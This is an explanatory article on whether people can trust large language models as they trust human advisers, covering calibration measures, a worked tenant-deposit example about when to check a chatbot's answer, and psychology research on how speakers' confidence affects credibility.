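# Whether AI models can be trusted as people are, and how their confidence affects reliance

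## What do trust, reliance, confidence and calibration mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and millions of people now ask them questions they might once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a well-read friend. When people decide whether to believe a human adviser, they look for signs such as how sure the adviser sounds, what reasons the adviser gives, how earlier advice turned out and whether the adviser means well. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers study how far those signs apply to models, but they do not always mean the same thing by "trust" or "confidence".

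Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $500 deposit, and the tenant asks a chatbot for the legal deadline for filing a claim. Within seconds, the chatbot gives a well-written answer that cites a statute and states a deadline. Checking the deadline on the court's website would take about 15 minutes, and the tenant has to decide whether that is worth the time.

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point to evaluations in which leading models cited invented court decisions with complete confidence, and to wrong drug dosages in medical answers. They worry most that these errors come without warning. Among the users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% reported that they always verify a model's answers and 11% that they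 never do. The remaining half or so check selectively, so they need a way to decide which answers to check.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on an output, or on an adviser, as if it were correct. If the tenant files by the date in the reply, the tenant has relied on the model. People can rely on a model whatever their attitude to it. A tenant who thinks chatbots are rubbish may still use one when the court's website is down. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers on people who take advice from AI, makes the same distinction, defining trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record.

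Trusting someone means relying on them while expecting more than performance, such as goodwill or commitment. If a tenant loses a deposit because a lawyer friend didn't bother to look up the deadline, the tenant has a complaint against the friend and may well call it a betrayal. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a model in this sense. Experiments on AI advice mostly use a weaker notion of trust, roughly the belief that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. A high "trust" score in such an experiment therefore need not mean that anyone expected goodwill from the software.

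Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, consists of the qualities that would make trust warranted, whether or not anyone notices them. Raees and Papangelis warn that users can misjudge a system's trustworthiness, which makes their reported trust a poor guide to it. For example, a smoother interface might raise trust without making the system's answers more accurate.

For this reason many researchers now measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people first give their own answer, then see the AI's, then choose whether to switch. They overrely if they drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and underrely if they keep a wrong answer when the AI's is right.

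Accepting every answer a model gives is not appropriate reliance, even when it works quite well. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a person who always accepts its answers will also get 90 right, perhaps more than they would have alone, but will have overrelied ten times. Raees and Papangelis describe this as merely complying with the system. To do better, the person needs a sign that helps distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, and the model's confidence is the obvious candidate.

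### Three things people call a model's confidence

What a model's confidence could be depends on how developers make the model. In pre-training, an algorithm feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, divided into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Raschka's *Next Token Prediction* explains that nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already there as the next token. Nobody marks statements as true or false either. The model learns which text is likely to follow which, and for well-documented facts that overlaps a great deal with what is true. Post-training, as UT Austin's slides *How Models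 Are Made* summarise it, then tunes the weights on demonstrations and on people's preferences, and so shapes how the model answers people.

The most direct measure of confidence is therefore a probability that the model already computes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This is a form of internal confidence, meaning certainty that a researcher can read from the model's computation. The probability falls as an answer gets longer, so researchers often correct for length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a total of only about 0.36. The probability can also be split between different wordings of the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gave these strings probabilities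 of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, the most likely string would have a probability of only 0.6, although the model had put 95% of its probability on the same answer. Researchers can get round this by asking the model the question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning.

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100, and will usually get a number. That number is stated confidence, which is the certainty a model expresses to the reader. The model produces the "90" in "I am 90% sure" the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number equals the probability that the answer is correct.

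A model also states its confidence through its wording, though more vaguely. "The deadline is 30 days" and "I believe it may be 30 days, but rules vary" give the tenant the same date with different degrees of confidence. Abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, is at the far end of the range. The tenant, like most users, sees only the text. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call confidence measures implicit when an outside observer infers them and explicit when the model puts them into words. They attribute some of the disagreement in this field to researchers using "confidence" for both.

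A claim about a model's confidence is incomplete until it specifies the measure, because different measures can conflict. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in several formats. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet in the cases with a stated confidence of 90 or more, the models passed 26.8% of the time. It is hard to say which of the two responses reflected the models' real confidence.

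### Calibration

Whichever measure of confidence we use, we want it to match how often the answers are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A source with this property at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so whether the tenant's one deadline turns out to be right or wrong can't show that "80%" was the wrong confidence to give it.

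The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of groups, |B_m| is the number of answers in group m, and acc and conf are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

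Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. If all five answers in the first group are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points. If two of the five in the second group are right, accuracy is 40% and the gap is 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, however. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence is 75%, accuracy is 70%, and the ECE falls to 0.05, because the model's underconfidence on the first five partly cancels its overconfidence on the rest. In one comparison on real data by Ghosh and colleagues, going from fifteen bins to ten cut the ECE of an internal measure from 0.050 to 0.034, with no change in the model or its answers. ECE also uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't show whether a model is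 overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. This difference is 5 points for the ten answers and was about 9 across the eleven models tested in the paper.

### The model that always says 70%

Another model could give the same ten answers, seven of them right, with 70% confidence in each. Its confidence would equal its accuracy, so its ECE would be zero and it would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above. But its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone tell which three answers are wrong. Lin and colleagues trace this point to DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on forecasting. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated over the year, but the forecasts won't help anyone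 decide which days to carry an umbrella.

This model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, with a tie counting as half a win. The model with two levels has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and the same confidence in 6, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. The model that always says 70% ties every time and scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

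Discrimination can also be perfect when calibration is very poor. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct for it by reading "99%" as "wrong". Relabelling can't fix a constant 70% in the same way, because right and wrong answers all have the same label.

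One number that responds to both properties is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. With the same ten answers throughout, the three imaginary models compare as follows.

| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
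|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.145 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.294 |

The constant model is much better calibrated by ECE, but the two-level model has a better (lower) Brier score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus resolution (how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones), plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the two-level model that is 0.025 − 0.090 + 0.210 = 0.145. The constant model's calibration penalty and resolution are both zero, so its score is 0.210.

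Ghosh and colleagues found this same reversal in practice. On the 842 questions for which they had all their measures, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, while agreement among repeated answers had an ECE of 0.068, about twice as bad. But agreement had double the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence scored well on ECE because, once calibrated, it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%, much like the lazy forecaster. The exact figures may not carry over from these small models to larger ones, but a low ECE alone is still not evidence that confidence can distinguish correct answers from errors.

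Comparing models by AUROC can also mislead. Servajean and Servajean point out that a system's skill at a task limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model may score higher simply because it is better at the task. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that adjusts for task skill.

### When is an answer worth checking?

For the tenant, all this matters only through the choice between looking up the deadline and not bothering. Let checking cost c and an unchecked error cost L, and let p be the chance that the answer is right. Assume for now that a check always catches an error. Skipping the check then loses (1 − p) × L on average, while checking loses c whatever happens. Skipping is the better choice when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which rearranges to

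$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If the quarter of an hour is worth 5 dollars and a wrong deadline would mean losing the deposit of 500, the threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 99%. Even a 90% chance of being right is too low, because skipping the check would save the tenant 5 dollars but cost 50 on average. If an error could cost at most 10 dollars, the threshold would drop to 50% and the same answer would be good enough to use without checking. A less effective check also lowers the threshold. With the 500-dollar deposit at stake, a check that catches only half of all errors is worth doing only when p is below 98%.

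Now suppose the chatbot states 99% but such answers are right only 90% of the time. A tenant who believes the stated number expects to lose 5 dollars either way and may as well skip the check, but the true expected loss from skipping it is 50 dollars. Among a hundred such tenants, ten lose their deposits, for a total of 5,000 dollars, when checking would have cost them 500 dollars in all. The opposite mistake costs much less, because underconfidence can waste at most the price of the check, whereas overconfidence can cost nearly all of L. If the chatbot stated 90% and was right 99.9% of the time, the tenant would spend 5 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents.

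Some calibration errors are harmless because they don't change the decision. The rule closely resembles Chow's rule (1970) in machine learning, which sets out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 0.8, a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Likewise, a chatbot that stated 95% when the truth was 80% would do our tenant no harm, since both figures call for a check, but ECE would still count the full 15-point gap. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that there are two thresholds when a person can also reject an answer without checking it: the person should accept answers above the upper threshold, reject those below the lower one, and check those in between.

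Discrimination can also save money in this example. With a model that always says 70%, a person who has ten questions like the deposit one must check all ten answers, at a cost of 50 dollars. Suppose the two-level model's record held in general, so that its "90%" answers were always right and its "60%" answers were right 40% of the time. Someone who knew this could check only the "60%" answers and spend 25 dollars. Someone who took the labels literally would check every answer, because both figures are below 99%, and would save nothing by using the better model.

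The rule also differs from appropriate reliance because it applies when someone decides whether to check an answer, while appropriate reliance is judged afterwards, by whether the advice they accepted was right. If a tenant accepts a 90% answer without checking it and it happens to be right, their reliance was appropriate, but skipping the check was still a bad bet.

Few people do this arithmetic, but some come close. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described checking more when an error would matter more, when their own knowledge was less useful for judging the answer, and when the answer seemed less logical. These considerations include the size of the loss and a rough estimate of p. The tenant can easily put a figure on the deposit, but p is harder to estimate because the reply may contain no number for it, only a statute, a date and a tone of voice.

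## How do people decide whom to believe?

Suppose the tenant had asked two people instead of a chatbot. A neighbour says the deadline is definitely 30 days. A cousin who once worked in a law office thinks it is 21 days but isn't certain. The tenant doesn't know enough law to tell which answer is right, so has to decide which speaker to believe.

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, who may be mistaken or lying. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk. Some of these mechanisms appear early. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already believe a kind informant over a malicious one, though children don't show that they understand a liar's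 statement to be false until about four. The ability to judge whether a speaker's confidence is deserved seems to develop later still. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that children aged five and six took account of how confident and how accurate informants were, but only adults took account of whether informants' confidence predicted their accuracy.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

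A speaker who knows the answer may still not give it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, therefore name three grounds for trusting someone: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant subject. If a tenant asks a cousin about a legal deadline, the cousin's years in a law office count for more if the office handled tenancies than if it handled patents. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts. The landlord's lawyer may know the deadline exactly but have no wish to help the tenant, while a neighbour who is fond of the tenant may repeat something half remembered. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

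The model defines trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can monitor or control them, and includes differences in how readily people trust. By this definition, a patient could trust a surgeon for skill alone. The philosopher Annette Baier thought trust required more, because she held that an expectation of goodwill separates it from reliance.

*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested the model in a 14-month field study that included a nine-month quasi-experiment, a comparison without random assignment. A more acceptable appraisal system raised employees' trust in top management, and employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity statistically explained the link. This supports the model as an account of what people respond to, but it doesn't show whether the managers deserved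 the extra trust. Employees have to judge that from the outside.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they disagree and the layperson has no time to become an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, ratings by third parties (including credentials), signs of their interests or biases, and their track records.

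Experts' arguments are of limited use to a layperson, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson cannot tell whether it is true. If the cousin says the time limit starts when the tenant hands back the keys, the tenant cannot confirm that just by thinking about it. But the tenant might still learn something from watching two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman also considers quick, smooth answers a possible but unreliable sign of mastery, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

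Agreement among experts can mislead too. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. He makes the point with probabilities. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert believing it. Together the two beliefs multiply the odds in favour of H by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not } H)}$$

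Suppose H starts at 50%, and each expert believes such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% when they are false. The first expert's belief multiplies the odds by 4, which raises H to 80%. If the second expert reaches the same view independently, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and H rises to 94%. If the second expert just copies the first, H stays at 80%. It also stays there if the second expert adopts the first's belief only half the time, as long as this is equally likely whether H is true or false. A second expert who isn't completely independent can still add some evidence, for example by reading the first expert's reasoning, looking hard for a flaw and finding none.

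An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because an interest can bias a sincere judgement. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the other experts they might consult share it too.

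Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. People who don't know the answers can still check an expert's past work, he argues, because many claims that only experts can judge at first become easy to check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, a customer who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell that it works after the repair. Since there are so many wrong ways to fix an air conditioner, a mechanic who keeps getting it right is unlikely to be guessing. Once people have verified a few experts this way, those experts can train others and vouch for them, which gives credentials some of their value.

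Often, though, no record is available. A juror can't research the past testimony of two expert witnesses, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". People seem to check advice against what they already believe instead. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* tested this with virtual advisers on a perceptual task. Even without being told the right answers, participants could learn how accurate and well calibrated an adviser was, apparently by noting how often the adviser agreed with them when they felt sure. This worked as long as the adviser's errors were independent of their own, but correlated errors distorted their trust. Similarly, a tenant who has read the same out-of-date leaflet as a neighbour will overestimate how much the neighbour knows.

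### Does sounding sure make people more credible?

The tenant has no credentials to compare and no past answers to look up, and can tell only that one speaker sounds surer than the other. Psychologists call the tendency to prefer the surer speaker the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other favoured the same direction each time but with 15 percentage points more confidence, giving an 80% chance of a rise where the first gave 65%. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought the adviser was.

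The students had some reason to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both advisers picked the right direction in 18 of 24 trials, and in each of those 18 the overconfident adviser looked better because that adviser had given the higher probability to what happened. Noticing the overconfidence requires comparing the stated percentages with the success rate over the whole series, which few people do in their heads. Some people do seem wary of very confident advisers. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation left little doubt.

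Preferring the surer speaker makes sense if people who know more are also surer. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of participants who earned money by identifying a target together. Only one member of each pair had strong information about the target. In the first experiment, on identifying faces, knowledge made people confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. But both partners wanted the right answer, so neither had anything to gain from bluffing.

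Confident speakers can lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In one, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure of it. After that, they found the uncertain witness more credible. In a follow-up by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), participants again chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident, and neither confidence alone nor accuracy alone could explain their choices. The researchers concluded that people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence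 about the speaker's calibration, and then judge by that evidence.

The students who read about stocks went on rewarding overconfidence, while those who read about witnesses punished it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the difference lay in how easy it was to check a person's accuracy. In their first study, 184 participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could then revise their guesses after hearing from an adviser. Each participant was given one of four fictional advisers. The adviser was either confident (95% sure on average) or hesitant (30%), and either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants saw the true weight each time.

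Participants rated accurate advisers slightly more credible when they were confident (4.00 on average) than when they were hesitant (3.67), but rated inaccurate advisers less credible when they were confident (2.23) than when they were hesitant (2.84). Sah and colleagues also measured influence, defined as how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference. Participants penalized overconfidence much more than underconfidence. They hardly minded when an adviser who was right every time claimed to be only 30% sure, although that is very poor calibration.

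In the second study, 377 people did a similar task under one of three conditions. Some learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, when they could earn at most two. The table gives the adviser's influence, where 1 means participants moved all the way to the advice.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
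|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other two are. Without feedback, accurate and inaccurate advisers had almost the same influence (0.77 and 0.79), as expected when people cannot tell them apart. When feedback required a fee, only 44% of participants ever bought it. Confident advisers made participants less likely to buy it, with 35% paying at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser, although confident advisers were wrong just as often. Among participants who never paid, confidence roughly doubled the adviser's influence, from 0.42 to 0.83. It made no difference among those who did pay, but participants chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

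The tenant is in a similar position to the people who had to pay, because checking the court's website would take 15 minutes. If the neighbour's certainty persuades the tenant not to look, the tenant skips the one check that could show that the certainty was unjustified. Credibility ratings would not necessarily reveal this. Participants without feedback rated a confident, accurate adviser well below one whose accuracy they had seen (3.54 against 4.41), but they moved their guesses about as far for both.

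In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) propose that listeners take confidence seriously because a confident speaker accepts a loss of reputation if the message proves unreliable. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident sender more. To test whether people simply turn against whichever adviser they followed, two of the four experiments also included a choice between senders who differed in competence. Participants followed the competent sender, but when the advice failed in the same way, their trust fell less than it did for the confident sender. It seems that people penalize the speaker specifically for the confidence.

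### When people are sure and wrong

The penalty can only keep speakers honest about what they think they know, and people often misjudge how much they know. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) found that lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases were overconfident overall. Lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated, and asking some of the lawyers to think of reasons they might not reach their goals did not improve their calibration either.

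Whether people overrate or underrate themselves depends partly on how hard the task is, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. According to Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. They also tend to believe they did worse than others on difficult tasks and better on easy ones. Both patterns make sense if people know only roughly how they did and even less about how others did. For example, most people might expect to score 5 on a ten-question quiz. If it is hard and they get 2, they might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for others. If it is easy and they get 8, they might guess 7 for themselves and 6 for others. A third kind of overconfidence, excessive certainty that one's beliefs are correct, is more persistent than the other two. The hard-easy effect is a problem for listeners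 because people most want advice on hard questions.

Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts make more accurate predictions than novices but also give narrower ranges, so the two groups often end up similarly overprecise, meaning that the truth falls outside their ranges more often than their confidence implies. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more pessimistic, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. How good experts are probably depends on the field and on how much they can learn from their mistakes. Extensive practice with clear, immediate feedback does reduce overconfidence, but few jobs provide it. Police officers, for instance, grow more confident with experience that they can spot a lie, though they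 seldom find out for certain whether a suspect was lying.

Other people can also make a speaker more confident without adding to what the speaker knows. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how, in the past, an investigator might have told a hesitant eyewitness that they had clearly picked the right person. The witness would then be surer the next time someone asked. By the trial, the jury would see an honest witness identify the suspect with high confidence, and would not know about the earlier doubt.

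In three studies from 2013, people who had acted more confident than their ability warranted kept their standing in a group even after the others saw their actual performance. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that these people kept their standing because they had shown their confidence through voice and posture and had never put it into words. To test this, they had participants choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. In the verbal condition, participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. In the nonverbal condition, the candidates talked only about matters such as where they came from, but the confident one spoke in an assured voice and, in one video, spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs. Participants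 then learned that both candidates had scored equally badly in the practice round (or, in the in-person experiment, that both had scored about average) and chose again. The table shows how many chose the confident candidate before and after.

| Experiment | Verbal: before → after | Nonverbal: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Male candidates (444 participants) | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Female candidates (311) | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
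| In-person meetings in the nonverbal condition (256) | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

About two thirds of participants still preferred the man with his arms over the chairs after seeing that his score was no better. He had made no false claim, but he had also given them no reason to prefer him. In a further experiment, both candidates responded to their poor scores by saying that they had never been confident at the task. Participants found this much more believable from a candidate whose confidence had been nonverbal (3.63 out of 6) than from one who had boasted in writing (2.33). Tenney and colleagues also tried removing this excuse by making clear which task the confidence concerned. Everyone watched the same videos of a man tapping at a tablet, either nodding and fluent or slow and hesitant. Half the participants believed he was doing the emotion task and half that he was rating products.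 Nonverbal overconfidence did count against him when his manner clearly concerned the task he then did badly on, so listeners will punish a confident manner if they know which claim it was about.

### What makes a sign informative?

A sign is useful to a listener only if it is more likely to accompany a true claim than a false one. Goldman's fraction measures this for a second expert's agreement, and the same test applies to a firm tone of voice or a kind manner. If speakers who are wrong are as likely to give the sign as speakers who are right, the fraction is 1 and the listener learns nothing from it.

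When speaker and listener want different things, the speaker's confidence is informative only if there is a penalty for being confidently wrong. Suppose a consultant gains 10 dollars by sounding certain and loses 100 dollars if a client discovers that the certain answer was wrong. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong and d the chance that the client checks. Sounding certain is profitable on average when q × d × 100 is less than 10. If half of all clients check, this requires q to be below 20%, so a client who hears certainty can infer that the consultant thinks the answer is at least 80% likely to be right. If only one client in twenty checks, the expected loss can never exceed 5 dollars, and the consultant does best to sound certain about everything. Sah and colleagues' participants checked confident advisers less, which weakens the deterrent. The penalty also fails if the speaker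 can deny having been sure. Even a heavy penalty doesn't make confidence accurate when the speaker misjudges q, as the lawyers did.

One theory is that overconfidence signals ability because it is a handicap. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* compares it to a peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only healthy birds can survive with it. Acting on an inflated view of oneself leads to failed businesses and bad risks, so perhaps only capable people can keep it up. If that is right, overconfidence is informative when people bear its consequences, but the theory gives no reason to be impressed by someone who is merely talking.

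A speaker's reasons help a listener decide whether to believe a claim if the listener can check them, or if the speaker's belief rests on them. When a mechanic says the belt needs replacing because it has cracked, the customer can look at the belt. If the reason is too technical for the customer to check, the customer can judge only how well the mechanic argues, which is evidence of expertise only to the extent that arguing that well takes expertise. A reason the speaker made up afterwards to support a guess may be flawless, but it doesn't show how likely the guess was to be right. If the neighbour heard "30 days" from someone in a bar and then thought of a sensible rationale for it, the tenant would do better to ask about the person in the bar.

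A track record is good evidence about someone only if it is their own and comes from similar tasks. Predicting an eclipse correctly doesn't show that an astronomer knows tenancy law, and a law firm's good results in the 1990s are poor evidence about an associate who joined last month. The tasks also need to be about equally hard, because people judge themselves badly when the difficulty changes. It isn't always obvious which tasks are similar. A novice may need some knowledge of the law to tell whether a cousin's ten years of work on commercial leases is relevant to a question about the deposit on a flat.

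Speakers have more reason to be accurate when a mistake would damage a reputation they depend on. A small-town lawyer who lives on referrals has more to lose by giving someone the wrong deadline than an anonymous stranger online does. But the effect also depends on what the reputation is for. Goldman mentions the expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly. That witness protects their reputation by testifying strongly for the defence, whether or not the defence is right.

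Finally, a sign of goodwill has to be hard to fake, and effort alone doesn't make it so. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), people trusted a promise more often when it had taken more work to make, but the people who made the laborious promises were not significantly more trustworthy. A cheat can put in the same effort as an honest person if the rewards are good enough. Speakers give better evidence of goodwill when they give up something a cheat would have kept, as when a mechanic tightens one bolt on a rattling car and tells the owner that it doesn't need the 400-dollar repair.

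## Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

If a chatbot tells the tenant that it is 90% sure of a 30-day deadline, that number is useful only if the model tends to give higher numbers when it is right. This is easier to test in a model than in a neighbour, because a model will answer thousands of questions with known answers and rate its confidence in each answer. In such tests, stated confidence usually rises with accuracy, but many models state too much confidence on hard questions, and some models' ratings are much further off than others'.

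### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta released in 2024 and 2025, and registered their plans in advance. Four of their six question sets were quiz or exam material: true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and reading questions from a US college admission test (SAT). For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers counted the most probable one as the model's answer. In a fifth set, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and the models only had to state how likely each one was to be correct. The researchers built the sixth set, LifeEval, for this study.

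On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and on HaluEval, where they put too much confidence in false answers. The science and reading questions were easy for the models, and all but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on them. So the nine-point gap depends partly on the choice of questions. If Michael and colleagues had used only the science questions, they would have found most models underconfident.

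When a test gets harder, a model's accuracy falls further than its confidence, because confidence responds less to difficulty. Psychologists see the same pattern in people, where it is called the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues think the cause is similar.

Their plan had no rule for scoring doubt expressed in words, so they dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. A model would therefore have earned no credit for hedging on exactly the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

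### Checking confidence against a life table

The logic puzzles differ from the science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing the two can't show that difficulty caused the overconfidence. A single right or wrong answer also can't show whether the model's confidence in that answer was justified. LifeEval avoids both problems by using questions about outcomes whose true probabilities are known.

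The researchers tell the model a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely it is that the guess falls within a certain number of years of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20). The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age. Let q_i be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance that a guess of k is within r years is

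$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving to age i, and the sum adds the chances of dying at each age that would make the guess correct.

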